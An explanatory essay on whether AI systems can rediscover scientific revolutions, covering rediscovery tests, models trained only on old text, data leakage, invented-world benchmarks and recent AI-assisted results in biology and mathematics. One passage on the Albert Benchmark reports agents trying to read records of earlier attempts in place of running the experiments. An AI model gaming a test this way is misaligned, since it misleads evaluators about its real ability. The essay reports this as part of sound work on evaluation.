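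David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training by reward, propose that AI systems learn from the world itself. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they warn that a system trained on human reasoning may inherit its mistakes. A system trained on the reasoning of 300 years ago, for example, might have approached physics in Newton's terms. In their view, people moved past each way of thinking by running experiments and changing their principles to fit the results. Silver and Sutton want agents to do the same over long periods, with rewards based on measurements such as a material's strength or carbon dioxide levels in the air. The user would set the goal, and the system would learn from the user's feedback which measurements to reward.

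This is a good answer to the worry that AI can only repeat what people have written. It could work well where experiments are quick and the goal is measurable, as in much of materials science. It is less convincing for revolutions, because a measurement can depend on the framework that needs replacing. The chemists' test for the "goodness" of air was a real measurement, but it misled both Priestley and Lavoisier because oxygen scored much like ordinary air. An agent rewarded according to that test could have missed oxygen despite plenty of experience of the world. Priestley noticed the difference only when he changed the test. An agent might do that too, but only if its reward allowed it to change the test.

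## Could an AI given only past knowledge rediscover a revolution?

Confirming a new theory can take decades, but we already know how past revolutions turned out. In a rediscovery test, researchers give a system only what people knew before a discovery and ask it to make that discovery. Demis Hassabis proposed the best-known version in February 2026. He suggested training a model only on text written up to around 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

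The cutoff year matters because Einstein introduced the equivalence principle in his 1907 review and used it in 1911 to predict that the sun bends starlight. The training text of a model with a 1911 cutoff could therefore include the step that Zahavy thinks language models can't take. The model would still have to search for the final equations, but he thinks current systems do that part well. A test of whether a model can take the step on its own would need training text that stops by about 1906.

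### The Einstein Test

In May 2026 David Benrimoh, David Harel and three other researchers set out a fuller protocol, which they call the Einstein Test:

1. The developers submit the system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. A committee of experts chooses a historical breakthrough and collects what people knew before it, leaving out everything later. The system may train on this material and consult it during the test, but it gets no other outside knowledge.
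3. The testing team describes the problems that scientists of the period had not solved, and tries not to point towards the answer.
4. Experts act as the system's research assistants. It can ask for the result of any experiment that was possible at the time. If an experiment was not possible, the system can design another, and the experts have to get it carried out.
5. The system runs until it announces an answer or gives up. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

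Letting the system request experiments improves on BACON, whose programmers chose its data. But the proposal shows how hard it is to describe a problem without giving away the answer. Its example for special relativity is to ask the system to explain time dilation (the slowing of moving clocks) or the behaviour of light. Nobody had observed time dilation in 1905, and it is a consequence of the theory the system is supposed to find.

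The criterion for passing is also questionable. A system that reproduced Poincaré's 1905 equations might pass even if, like him, it kept the ether, although discarding the ether was the step that made special relativity revolutionary.

### Models that have read only old text

According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), telling a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't reliably remove what the model knows about later events. Several groups have therefore trained new models entirely on old text, although this is much more expensive.

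Michael Hla's *Machina Mirabilis* (2026) is the most direct attempt to have an AI rediscover a revolution in physics. Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on text from before 1900. He then gave it observations from the experiments behind quantum theory and relativity. Some of its answers stated that light is made of definite quantities of energy, or suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Hla thought the model was too small to reason properly and saw only glimpses of intuition.

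Those answers resemble Einstein's packets of light and his happiest thought, but he developed both ideas much further. His packets led to an equation that Millikan could test, whereas "definite quantities of energy" yields no predictions until someone specifies how large the quantities are. Readers who know quantum theory can easily fill in the rest. A model trained on nineteenth-century books could also have encountered the idea of light particles many times in accounts of Newton.

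*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a larger model with a later cutoff. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. The paper quotes Hassabis's question about general relativity, but Talkie can't be used to answer it, because books published by 1930 already covered relativity and quantum mechanics. The paper suggests testing such models on later inventions, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent or Alan Turing's 1936 paper describing an abstract computing machine.

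The closest they have come is a test of computer programming. They showed models trained on pre-1931 text a few Python programs and asked for new ones. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, the model saw a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This suggests some grasp of reversing an operation, which is interesting in a model that has never read about computers, but it is far from producing a new theory of gravity.

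Later knowledge can leak into the training data of a model meant to learn only from old text. Strict filtering reduces this leakage, but it leaves even less text, when there is already too little to train a strong model. The description of the problem can also reveal the answer, even if the training data contains no later knowledge.

### How the future leaks in

Talkie's training data should contain nothing from after 1930, but the model can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can slip in when a library catalogues a modern edition under its original date, or when an editor adds an introduction or footnotes to an old book. Levine and colleagues trained a filter to find such documents, but it missed some.

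Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to be stricter. They removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' details from 54 billion tokens of text and used it to train TypewriterLM, a model with 7.2 billion parameters. Information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964 still leaked into the model. They traced both leaks to periodicals that the library had dated by the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could count as pre-1913 text.

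Modern knowledge can also enter after the main training, when developers teach a model to answer questions. GPT-1900 learned to do this from answers that a modern language model had written. During Talkie's training, one modern model graded its replies and another conversed with it. Such models can have an influence without mentioning relativity, because a modern grader may give higher scores to answers that sound like modern science. Luo and colleagues avoided most of this influence by allowing only answers whose words came from an old source passage, apart from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this".

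To check for leaks, they measured how much descriptions of historical events surprise a model:

surprise = −log₂(p) / n

Here p is the probability the model gives to the whole description, and n is the description's length in bytes (roughly, characters). If a model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰, the surprise is 1.2 bits per byte. For models trained on old text, surprise rose around the cutoff and stayed higher afterwards, while for a modern Llama model it stayed about the same throughout, so the cutoffs had an effect. But an average over hundreds of events can't show whether a few facts from after the cutoff got into the training text.

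Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about 1,744 events. No model gave both the right year and correct further details for more than 0.1% of the events after its cutoff. This offers only limited reassurance that later knowledge didn't leak into the training data, because GPT-1900 managed it for only 5.6% of the events before its cutoff. A model that fails to retain most of what it was supposed to learn will also fail to retain most of what leaked, and a stronger model would retain more of both. For a test of general relativity, a leaked footnote about curved spacetime also matters much more than a leaked mention of the United Nations.

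### Too little to read

Luo and colleagues also gave several models multiple-choice science questions written for schoolchildren. Most of the questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25% right. The last column of the table shows the percentage of pre-cutoff events that a version of the model trained to answer questions recalled correctly.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easier science questions | Harder science questions | Past events recalled |
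|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% | 5.6% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 6.2% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 34.5% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | Not tested |

The model from *Machina Mirabilis* did no better than guessing on the harder questions, so its apparent insights about light and gravity probably came more from the prompts or luck than from an understanding of physics. The comparison with Qwen is somewhat unfair because the questions are in modern English. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a separate test of common sense in the style of 1800, Qwen still led, but its score fell from 66.2% to 54.0% while TypewriterLM's rose from 36.2% to 40.0%.

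The shortage of old text is the main reason for the gap. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as Talkie had. Much of the old text also contains errors because software transcribed it from scans. Levine and colleagues found that training on ordinary machine transcriptions was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions of the same texts, although simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. More accurate modern software tends to insert modern facts, which would ruin the test.

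A further problem for a test in physics is that these collections are mostly in English. Einstein and Planck published in German, and Poincaré mostly in French. Books from Harvard's library make up almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text, and papers from the Royal Society just 0.13%. Software that struggles with complicated page layouts has probably garbled many of the equations too. These models' training text therefore contains much less of the relevant physics than a good student in Zurich had read at the time.

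Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. That would allow a much better test than any so far, but the model would still be far weaker than the systems people have in mind when they ask whether AI could make a revolution. Modern models are even better at answering questions about the past. When *Chronologic* (2026) tested models on earlier periods, the conversational version of Talkie scored 22.6 and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.2. Researchers currently have to choose between a strong model trained on text that contains the answer and a weak one whose training text probably doesn't.

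### When the question contains the answer

Another approach is to use a strong model but disguise the discovery so that the model can't recognise it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test of this on a modern model with 20 billion parameters. The model saw pairs of rival explanations and had to choose the one that reinterpreted the evidence, as Einstein had reinterpreted Lorentz's equations. Three of the five pairs came from history and two were invented. With the real names, the model chose correctly in 87% of 60 trials. When the researchers replaced every name, it scored 48%, about what guessing would give.

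The quasicrystal dispute is the clearest case. The model always preferred Shechtman's explanation to Pauling's when it saw the original terms, but only half the time without them. It chose relativity every time, even when the terms were disguised, because the expression 1/√(1 − v²) is recognisable whatever letters are used. These results are good evidence that a model can seem to understand a revolution when it only remembers which theory won. They are weaker evidence about the best current models, since this one was small. The task was also far easier than rediscovery, because somebody had already written down the right answer.

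Models trained on old text are less likely to recognise the answer, but a prompt can still hint at it. Testers have to tell a model whose training text ends before 1900 about later experiments, such as Philipp Lenard's 1902 measurements of the photoelectric effect. Physicists in 1905 had to notice that these measurements mattered among hundreds of others. If a prompt contains only the results that turned out to matter, the testers have already made that selection for the model. A prompt about Einstein's accelerating lift would give away even more.

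It might help to mix the important observations with all the others physicists were discussing at the time, including some that turned out to be mistakes. The system would then have to decide which to explain and which to distrust, as scientists do with anomalies.

### Recent discoveries

Researchers can avoid the shortage of old text by testing modern models on work that appeared after the models were trained. *AInstein* (Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, 2025) used 1,214 papers accepted in 2025 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One language model turned each paper's abstract into a statement of the problem that left out the solution. Another proposed a solution without looking anything up and revised it in response to criticism. A language-model judge then decided whether the proposal would solve the problem and whether it matched the published solution.

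The best system solved about 74% of the problems by this measure but matched the published solution for only 19%. In a separate blind comparison on newer papers, twenty researchers judged which solution better solved each problem. When they had a preference, they chose the models' solution over the published one 73.5% of the time. The researchers often disagreed with one another, though, and nobody carried out any of the proposals, so these results don't show whether the proposals would work.

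In one success, two models independently proposed the published solution to a problem about computer memory for data with a branching structure, which was to extend a known kind of memory to curved space. In one failure, the problem was how to speed up AI agents. The published solution borrowed from the design of processors, which predict their next operations and start them early, but the models suggested only standard ways of making software faster. Mishra and colleagues repeatedly found that models did well when a solution used familiar methods from the same field and badly when it needed an analogy from another. Maxwell's idle wheels were an analogy of this kind, so this weakness could make it harder for AI to rediscover a revolution.

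Mishra and colleagues also describe a version of *AInstein* that turns landmark discoveries into puzzles without their technical vocabulary. That would be closer to Hassabis's proposal, but as with the relativity formula, removing the vocabulary may not be enough. The machine-learning papers avoid most of this problem, although some may have been online before the models' training ended. Nearly all of them were normal science, which is their main drawback.

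### From Kepler to Newton

Researchers can prevent later knowledge from leaking into a model by training it only on simulated data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* to test whether a model that learns to predict orbits, as Kepler did, also learns the law of gravitation that Newton used to explain them. They simulated planets orbiting many different suns, recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals, and trained a neural network to predict the next positions. The network predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data.

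They then trained it a little further on a few examples of the force on a planet. Newton's law is

F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that had already learned this law would need only a few examples to work out that a planet twice as far away feels a quarter of the force. This model's forces were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that would describe them, they got nonsense, and a different formula for each set of solar systems. It had apparently learned a collection of tricks for predicting orbits rather than a single law.

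The network's failure to learn Newton's law of gravity is a serious problem for the idea that a model will discover theories just by getting better at prediction. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the law failed to emerge even with 20 billion tokens of data. But nothing in the network's training required a theory of force. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so each planet repeated an ellipse, and a model can continue an ellipse without a theory of what causes it. Newton also studied falling bodies, the moon and the tides, and he looked for one law that would cover them all. The network was also small, about the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

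A system designed to look for laws does better. *AI-Newton* (2025) describes a program that defines its own concepts from simulated experiments and combines them into general laws. The program recovered Newton's second law and his law of gravitation without any built-in physics. Its designers still chose the experiments and gave it a way to write concepts and laws as formulas. It therefore shares some of BACON's limitations, though it does much more on its own.

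*Nothing from Something* (Zeng, Griffiths and Lake, 2026) tested an even simpler discovery, the number zero. Small language models trained on arithmetic could not work out how to use zero without seeing it, but they improved a great deal after tens or hundreds of examples. Models pretrained on ordinary text needed about half as many. Like most people, these models could learn the new idea from others more easily than they could invent it.

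### Invented worlds

Researchers can also test AI on made-up laws of nature that no book contains. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* as an alternative to historical tests. In *Unsatz* (2026), language models run experiments on simulated systems and must work out both the structure of the equations and the numbers in them. The best of nine models solved 48 of 80 systems. Even strong models often found which parts of a system affected one another but wrote inadequate equations for them, then accepted changes that fitted the existing data better. The models would have caught both mistakes by testing a theory where it was likely to fail, as Popper thought scientists should.

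Leaks can also happen in tests with invented rules, such as the Albert Benchmark run by ARIA (2026), the British government's agency for ambitious research. In early runs, some agents found records of previous attempts and tried to read those instead of doing the experiments. ARIA could fix this by hiding the files, but keeping relativity out of hundreds of billions of words is much harder.

Designers of invented worlds have to write down the laws first, so a system can succeed by searching among the kinds of laws that designers tend to choose. Real revolutions are difficult partly because the right law may be of a kind nobody has considered. Invented worlds are therefore better tests of how well a system experiments and handles its own mistakes than of whether it can replace a framework.

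### What a pass or a failure would show

If a model with no knowledge of relativity produced the 1915 equations of general relativity from the physics of 1906, without helpful prompts, that would be strong evidence that a revolution can come from reasoning a machine can do. It would also refute the claim that a system trained only on text can't make Einstein's jump. Producing special relativity would be weaker evidence, since physicists were so close to it in 1905.

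The testers would also have to report how often the model was wrong. If each run has a one in 1,000 chance of producing the right theory, the chance of seeing it at least once in 5,000 runs is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

If an AI made thousands of failed attempts and one correct one, somebody who knows the answer could pick it out, but nobody could have done that in 1915. This is Boden's point about judging new ideas. A fair test would make the system choose one theory and defend it. The Einstein Test partly does this, because it ends when the system insists on a wrong answer.

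Even a system that passed the test fairly would not have done everything a revolutionary scientist has to do. By choosing gravity as the problem and 1906 as the knowledge cutoff, the testers assure the system that the problem can be solved, an assurance Kuhn's puzzle-solvers also have. Planck, by contrast, is said to have advised Einstein against working on gravity. The system also would not have to persuade anyone, because physicists already accept the theory.

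For now, a model's failure to find general relativity would show very little about what stronger models could do, because the available models have trouble with school science. Failure by a strong model with good data would be more informative, but Poincaré, Abraham and Nordström also failed to find the theory, and nobody concludes that they could only do normal science. The right comparison is with good physicists of the time, nearly all of whom would have failed Hassabis's test.

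A system could also fail by finding a different reasonable answer, as the models in *AInstein* may often have done. For example, a system that proposed Nordström's theory from the physics of 1911 would fail the test despite doing original work. Leading physicists took that theory seriously, and astronomers didn't refute its prediction about starlight until 1919.

Shalyt and colleagues point out that an AI might pass such tests and still make no comparable discoveries about the real world. They think the obstacle might then be physics itself, because the remaining theories could be too complicated to find or impossible to test with current experiments. Another explanation is that every rediscovery test starts with a problem people already know is solvable.

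## What have AI systems discovered so far?

AI systems have predicted the shapes of nearly all known proteins, suggested a drug for an eye disease and, in 2026, settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Most of these results were new, so the systems could not simply have reproduced them from training data, as they can in a rediscovery test. But people usually did part of the work, sometimes including the part that would matter most in a scientific revolution. When judging each result, it helps to know who chose the problem, had the idea and checked the answer.

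### Predicting the shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Finding one protein's shape by experiment can take months or years. Around 1960, Christian Anfinsen unravelled a small protein and found that it folded back into its working shape without help from a cell. The order of the amino acids therefore seemed to determine the shape, and predicting the shape from that order became a puzzle in Kuhn's sense. Every two years from 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP collected proteins whose shapes experimenters had worked out but not yet published. They gave the amino acid sequences to competing teams and graded the predicted shapes out of 100.

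DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a protein structure prediction contest, in 2020. The system compares versions of a protein from many species, using a clue biologists had used since the 1990s. If two places in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. A neural network trained on about 170,000 known structures uses these hints to predict the positions of the atoms, and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded about 90 as comparable to experimental results. DeepMind has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

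Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold. The work was normal science, though of the highest importance, because DeepMind's researchers assumed Anfinsen's principle, chose what kind of evidence the network would use, and designed the program for one problem. AlphaFold doesn't explain how a protein chain folds into its shape, so part of the original problem is still open.

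### Did the AI already have the answer?

Google's AI Co-Scientist, announced in February 2025, is meant for less well-defined questions. It consists of language-model agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in simulated debates. The results of the debates determine each hypothesis's Elo rating, a type of score also used to rank chess players.

José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London tested Co-Scientist on a question they had just answered themselves. They study short pieces of DNA that spread between bacteria much as viruses do. Each piece makes its own protein shell but needs a virus's tail to get into a new cell. A tail fits only certain species, so the team had wondered how identical pieces ended up in very different species. Its experiments showed that the shells can leave a cell without a tail and then pick up tails from several kinds of virus.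 The team had not published this when it put the question to Co-Scientist. Two days later, the system returned five hypotheses and ranked the team's answer first.

*New Scientist* reported the following month that the material the team gave Co-Scientist included the team's 2023 paper, which showed that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses. The researchers thought then that the DNA could use only tails from a virus in the same cell, so Co-Scientist had to drop that one restriction. Penadés said that all the parts of the answer were already in print and that the system had put them together.

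This case is closer to a good rediscovery test than to a discovery. The system dropped a restriction that had held up the experts for a while, which is sometimes what a discovery needs. But the output would look the same whether the system had identified the restriction as unfounded or had never considered it. Without the team's experiments, the right answer would have been one of five untested guesses.

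A similar dispute followed in September 2026, when Anthropic said that its language model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen told the *New York Times* that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the case is poor evidence that a model can make such a discovery without being told where to look. Disputes like this will probably become more common, because scientists now discuss a lot of unpublished work with the models that companies later credit with discoveries.

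### Giving the AI more of the work

FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, gave its system Robin a larger share of the research. Robin combines language-model agents that search the literature with one that analyses data. The researchers chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which destroys the central vision of many older people. Robin read about its causes and suggested helping a layer of cells behind the retina clear the debris that light-sensing cells shed. It proposed drugs that might do this. People tested them on cells in dishes, and Robin analysed the results and suggested what to try next. It settled on ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. It also proposed an experiment to find out how the drug works, which pointed to a gene that helps cells get rid of fats.

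FutureHouse first described its system Robin in May 2025, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. Kulkarni and Simon's program KEKADA worked in a similar loop but only retraced a known discovery, whereas Robin suggested a drug use that, according to FutureHouse, nobody had proposed before. The idea was not very far from existing knowledge, since laboratories already used a related drug to grow the retinal cells involved. Many drugs that work on cells in a dish fail in patients, so nobody can yet say how important the result is.

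Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how agents perform when they do nearly all the research. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with another company's model had much the same outcome. Two papers are a very small sample, and researchers may prefer their own approach to a question they posed. Still, the agents got the software to run, which is easy to check, but failed at the work that depended on a researcher's judgement.

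### Mathematics before September 2026

AI systems have gone furthest in mathematics, as the comparison with games would suggest, because Lean can check proofs without human review. The first big claims were discouraging. In 2025 OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but they quickly had to withdraw the claim, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. They had relied on a website that listed a problem as open if its owner, Thomas Bloom, did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in papers that Bloom had missed.

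By the following summer, some of the claims were holding up. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. Another mathematician had suggested the problem to him. Several independent mathematicians have since verified the disproof, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

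### Making a fluid blow up

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow, and engineers use them to design aircraft. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of seven unsolved problems. One is whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, or "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

A much simpler equation shows how this can happen. If a speed v starts at 1 and always grows at a rate of v², then after t seconds it is 1/(1 − t). It reaches 10 after 0.9 seconds, 100 after 0.99 seconds and infinity after one second. A fluid's motion can also feed on itself, but viscosity, its internal friction, works against this. For a fluid of constant density that nobody can compress, the main equation is

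∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the velocity, p the pressure (divided by the density), ν the viscosity and f any outside force, such as stirring. The equation is Newton's second law for each small bit of fluid, with acceleration on the left and forces on the right.

The prize problem allows an outside force, f, but requires it to stay smooth. Without that requirement the problem would be easy, because a mathematician could choose a motion that blows up, put it into the equation and calculate what f has to be. But an f calculated this way normally becomes infinite too. For f to stay smooth, the huge terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity have to cancel each other almost exactly.

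People had already done much of the work on this problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that ten years ago hardly anyone believed the equations could blow up. That began to change after 2013, when Thomas Hou and Guo Luo found a blowup in a related problem with no viscosity. Diego Córdoba and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa then developed a quite different method, which adds infinitely many layers of well-behaved motion so that the total blows up. The force they needed was still too rough for the prize problem.

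In September 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model took the last step. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two of the Clay problems. Its staff gave every official version of the problem to different groups of agents, including versions that ask for a proof that blowup never happens, so the agents were not told which answer was right. When a smaller group solved a related problem without viscosity, the staff moved agents from the other Clay problems and gave them that solution. They also collected useful ideas from each group and passed them to the others. After 88 hours a group of about 10,000 agents had a proof. These agents had produced about 130 billion tokens, half as much text as the training set of Talkie, the model of pre-1931 English. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing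 cost at several million dollars.

The agents could read a saved copy of the internet, and Quanta says the proof relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called them the heroes of the story. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved related problems with Alpöge and several AI models, questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from their unpublished drafts. OpenAI denied it. It first said it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but later said an internal investigation had ruled out any influence.

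GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, translated the proof into Lean in 17 hours, and Lean accepted it, which gives mathematicians good reason to believe the result. But in October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the one in OpenAI's written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The written proof is 166 pages long and very hard to follow. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians who tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the paper would need serious rewriting before it could teach the field much.

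The Clay Institute said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". The version with no outside force was still open, and on 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a blowup in that version too. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that they had not released a file of numerical data that a key step depends on, so others could not yet fully check the result.

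### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped them into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, so if each family answers one problem, the release covers about 9% of them. Most of the results came from one fixed procedure that used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

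OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replied that people should treat this claim as unverified until others can run the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would show how hard the solved ones were.

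If the claim is even roughly right, it fits Derek de Solla Price's calculation that chance leaves many discoveries unmade. A model that solves hundreds of open problems in a few hours each is probably finding many discoveries that needed an able person's attention more than exceptional talent. The most striking results seem to have been harder to get. The standard procedure did not produce the proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function or the proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Clay Millennium Prize problem.

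The quality of the release was uneven. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because one had a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript, and it revised 14 others. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about those that Lean has not checked. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) repeats an account that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own area and found only seven relevant, and only one with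 a Lean proof.

The model may also have chosen some of the problems in the release. Several mathematicians suspected this because they doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of some of the questions, which were too specialised or went against what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer when *Scientific American* asked. If the mathematicians are right, the model has started to generate its own questions, which Thomas Wolf said AI's good students could not do. It would still matter how many poor questions it produced for each good one, and who picked out the good ones.

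### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function connects the whole numbers with the primes, the numbers that only 1 and themselves divide:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … = the product of 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ) over every prime p

These formulas work when s is greater than 1. Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The values of s that make the extended function zero are called its zeros. Some are easy to find, and the rest all have a real part between 0 and 1. In 1859 Riemann suggested that these remaining zeros all have a real part of exactly ½.

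The positions of the zeros limit how unevenly the primes can be distributed. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any number x. If no zero has a real part greater than θ, the estimate is wrong by at most about x^θ, ignoring smaller factors. For a long time nobody could prove that the zeros satisfy this condition for any θ below 1. OpenAI's October release included a proof for θ = 7/8, a result known as the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. For example, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰. The October result limits the error in that estimate to about 10⁷⁰, while the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10⁴⁰.

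Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through the October proof. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* that the proof combines many ideas people had already toyed with but never managed to put together. In Boden's terms, the proof is an example of combinational creativity.

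On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic had already asked Claude for a proof in the summer. According to Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed, while its human supervisors mostly told it to keep going. It ended up with a smaller result about how many zeros have a real part of ½. James Maynard, who won a Fields Medal for his work on primes, saw no way to prove the hypothesis itself with methods of that kind. The proof announced three months later apparently uses a different approach.

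Alpöge did much more than encourage Claude this time. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a crucial chain of transformations. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert on the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes a press report in which Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. According to the same report, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof on the same day after almost twelve years of work without AI. His former supervisor considers it credible. If Masullo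 can finish it, this will be another of the simultaneous discoveries that Merton described.

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean code, more than any person could read, instead of a conventional paper. Lean shows only that the code proves the statement written in it, so somebody also had to confirm that this statement was the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) did so the next day. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had examined, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves that exact statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted it, so a mistake in the proof would have to get past all of them.

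Nobody fully understands the proof yet. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the checks and wrote a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler claims but does not prove any of them outright in ordinary mathematical language. On 25 November, a group at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof's code to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length. This suggests that most of the original code was unnecessary and that people will eventually be able to read the argument.

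### Which results are of prize rank?

| Case | Who chose the problem | Who had the main idea | Who checked it | Importance | Did it replace a framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Biologists | DeepMind's researchers, using a known clue | CASP, against experiments | Nobel Prize | No |
| Co-Scientist on gene transfer | Penadés's team | The team first, then the system, which had the team's 2023 paper to build on | The team, before it asked | Moderate | No |
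| Robin on macular degeneration | FutureHouse | Robin, from published work | FutureHouse, in cultured cells | Depends on trials in patients | No |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | The Clay Institute and OpenAI | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa for the method, OpenAI's agents for the last step | Lean, and mathematicians in part | Prize rank | No |
| The 722 manuscripts | OpenAI, or possibly the model | The model, often with known methods | Lean for about 42% of the main results, experts for a few others | From minor to prize rank | Probably not |
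| Riemann hypothesis | Riemann, and Alpöge | Alpöge for the approach, Claude for key steps | Several Lean checkers | Prize rank | Not known yet |

Mathematics has no Nobel Prize, so the best comparison is the Fields Medal. According to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, Rutgers mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a person who had proved the October result on the zeta function would have won "an instant Fields Medal". The full Riemann hypothesis is a much stronger result. AI systems have therefore already made large contributions to prize-level discoveries.

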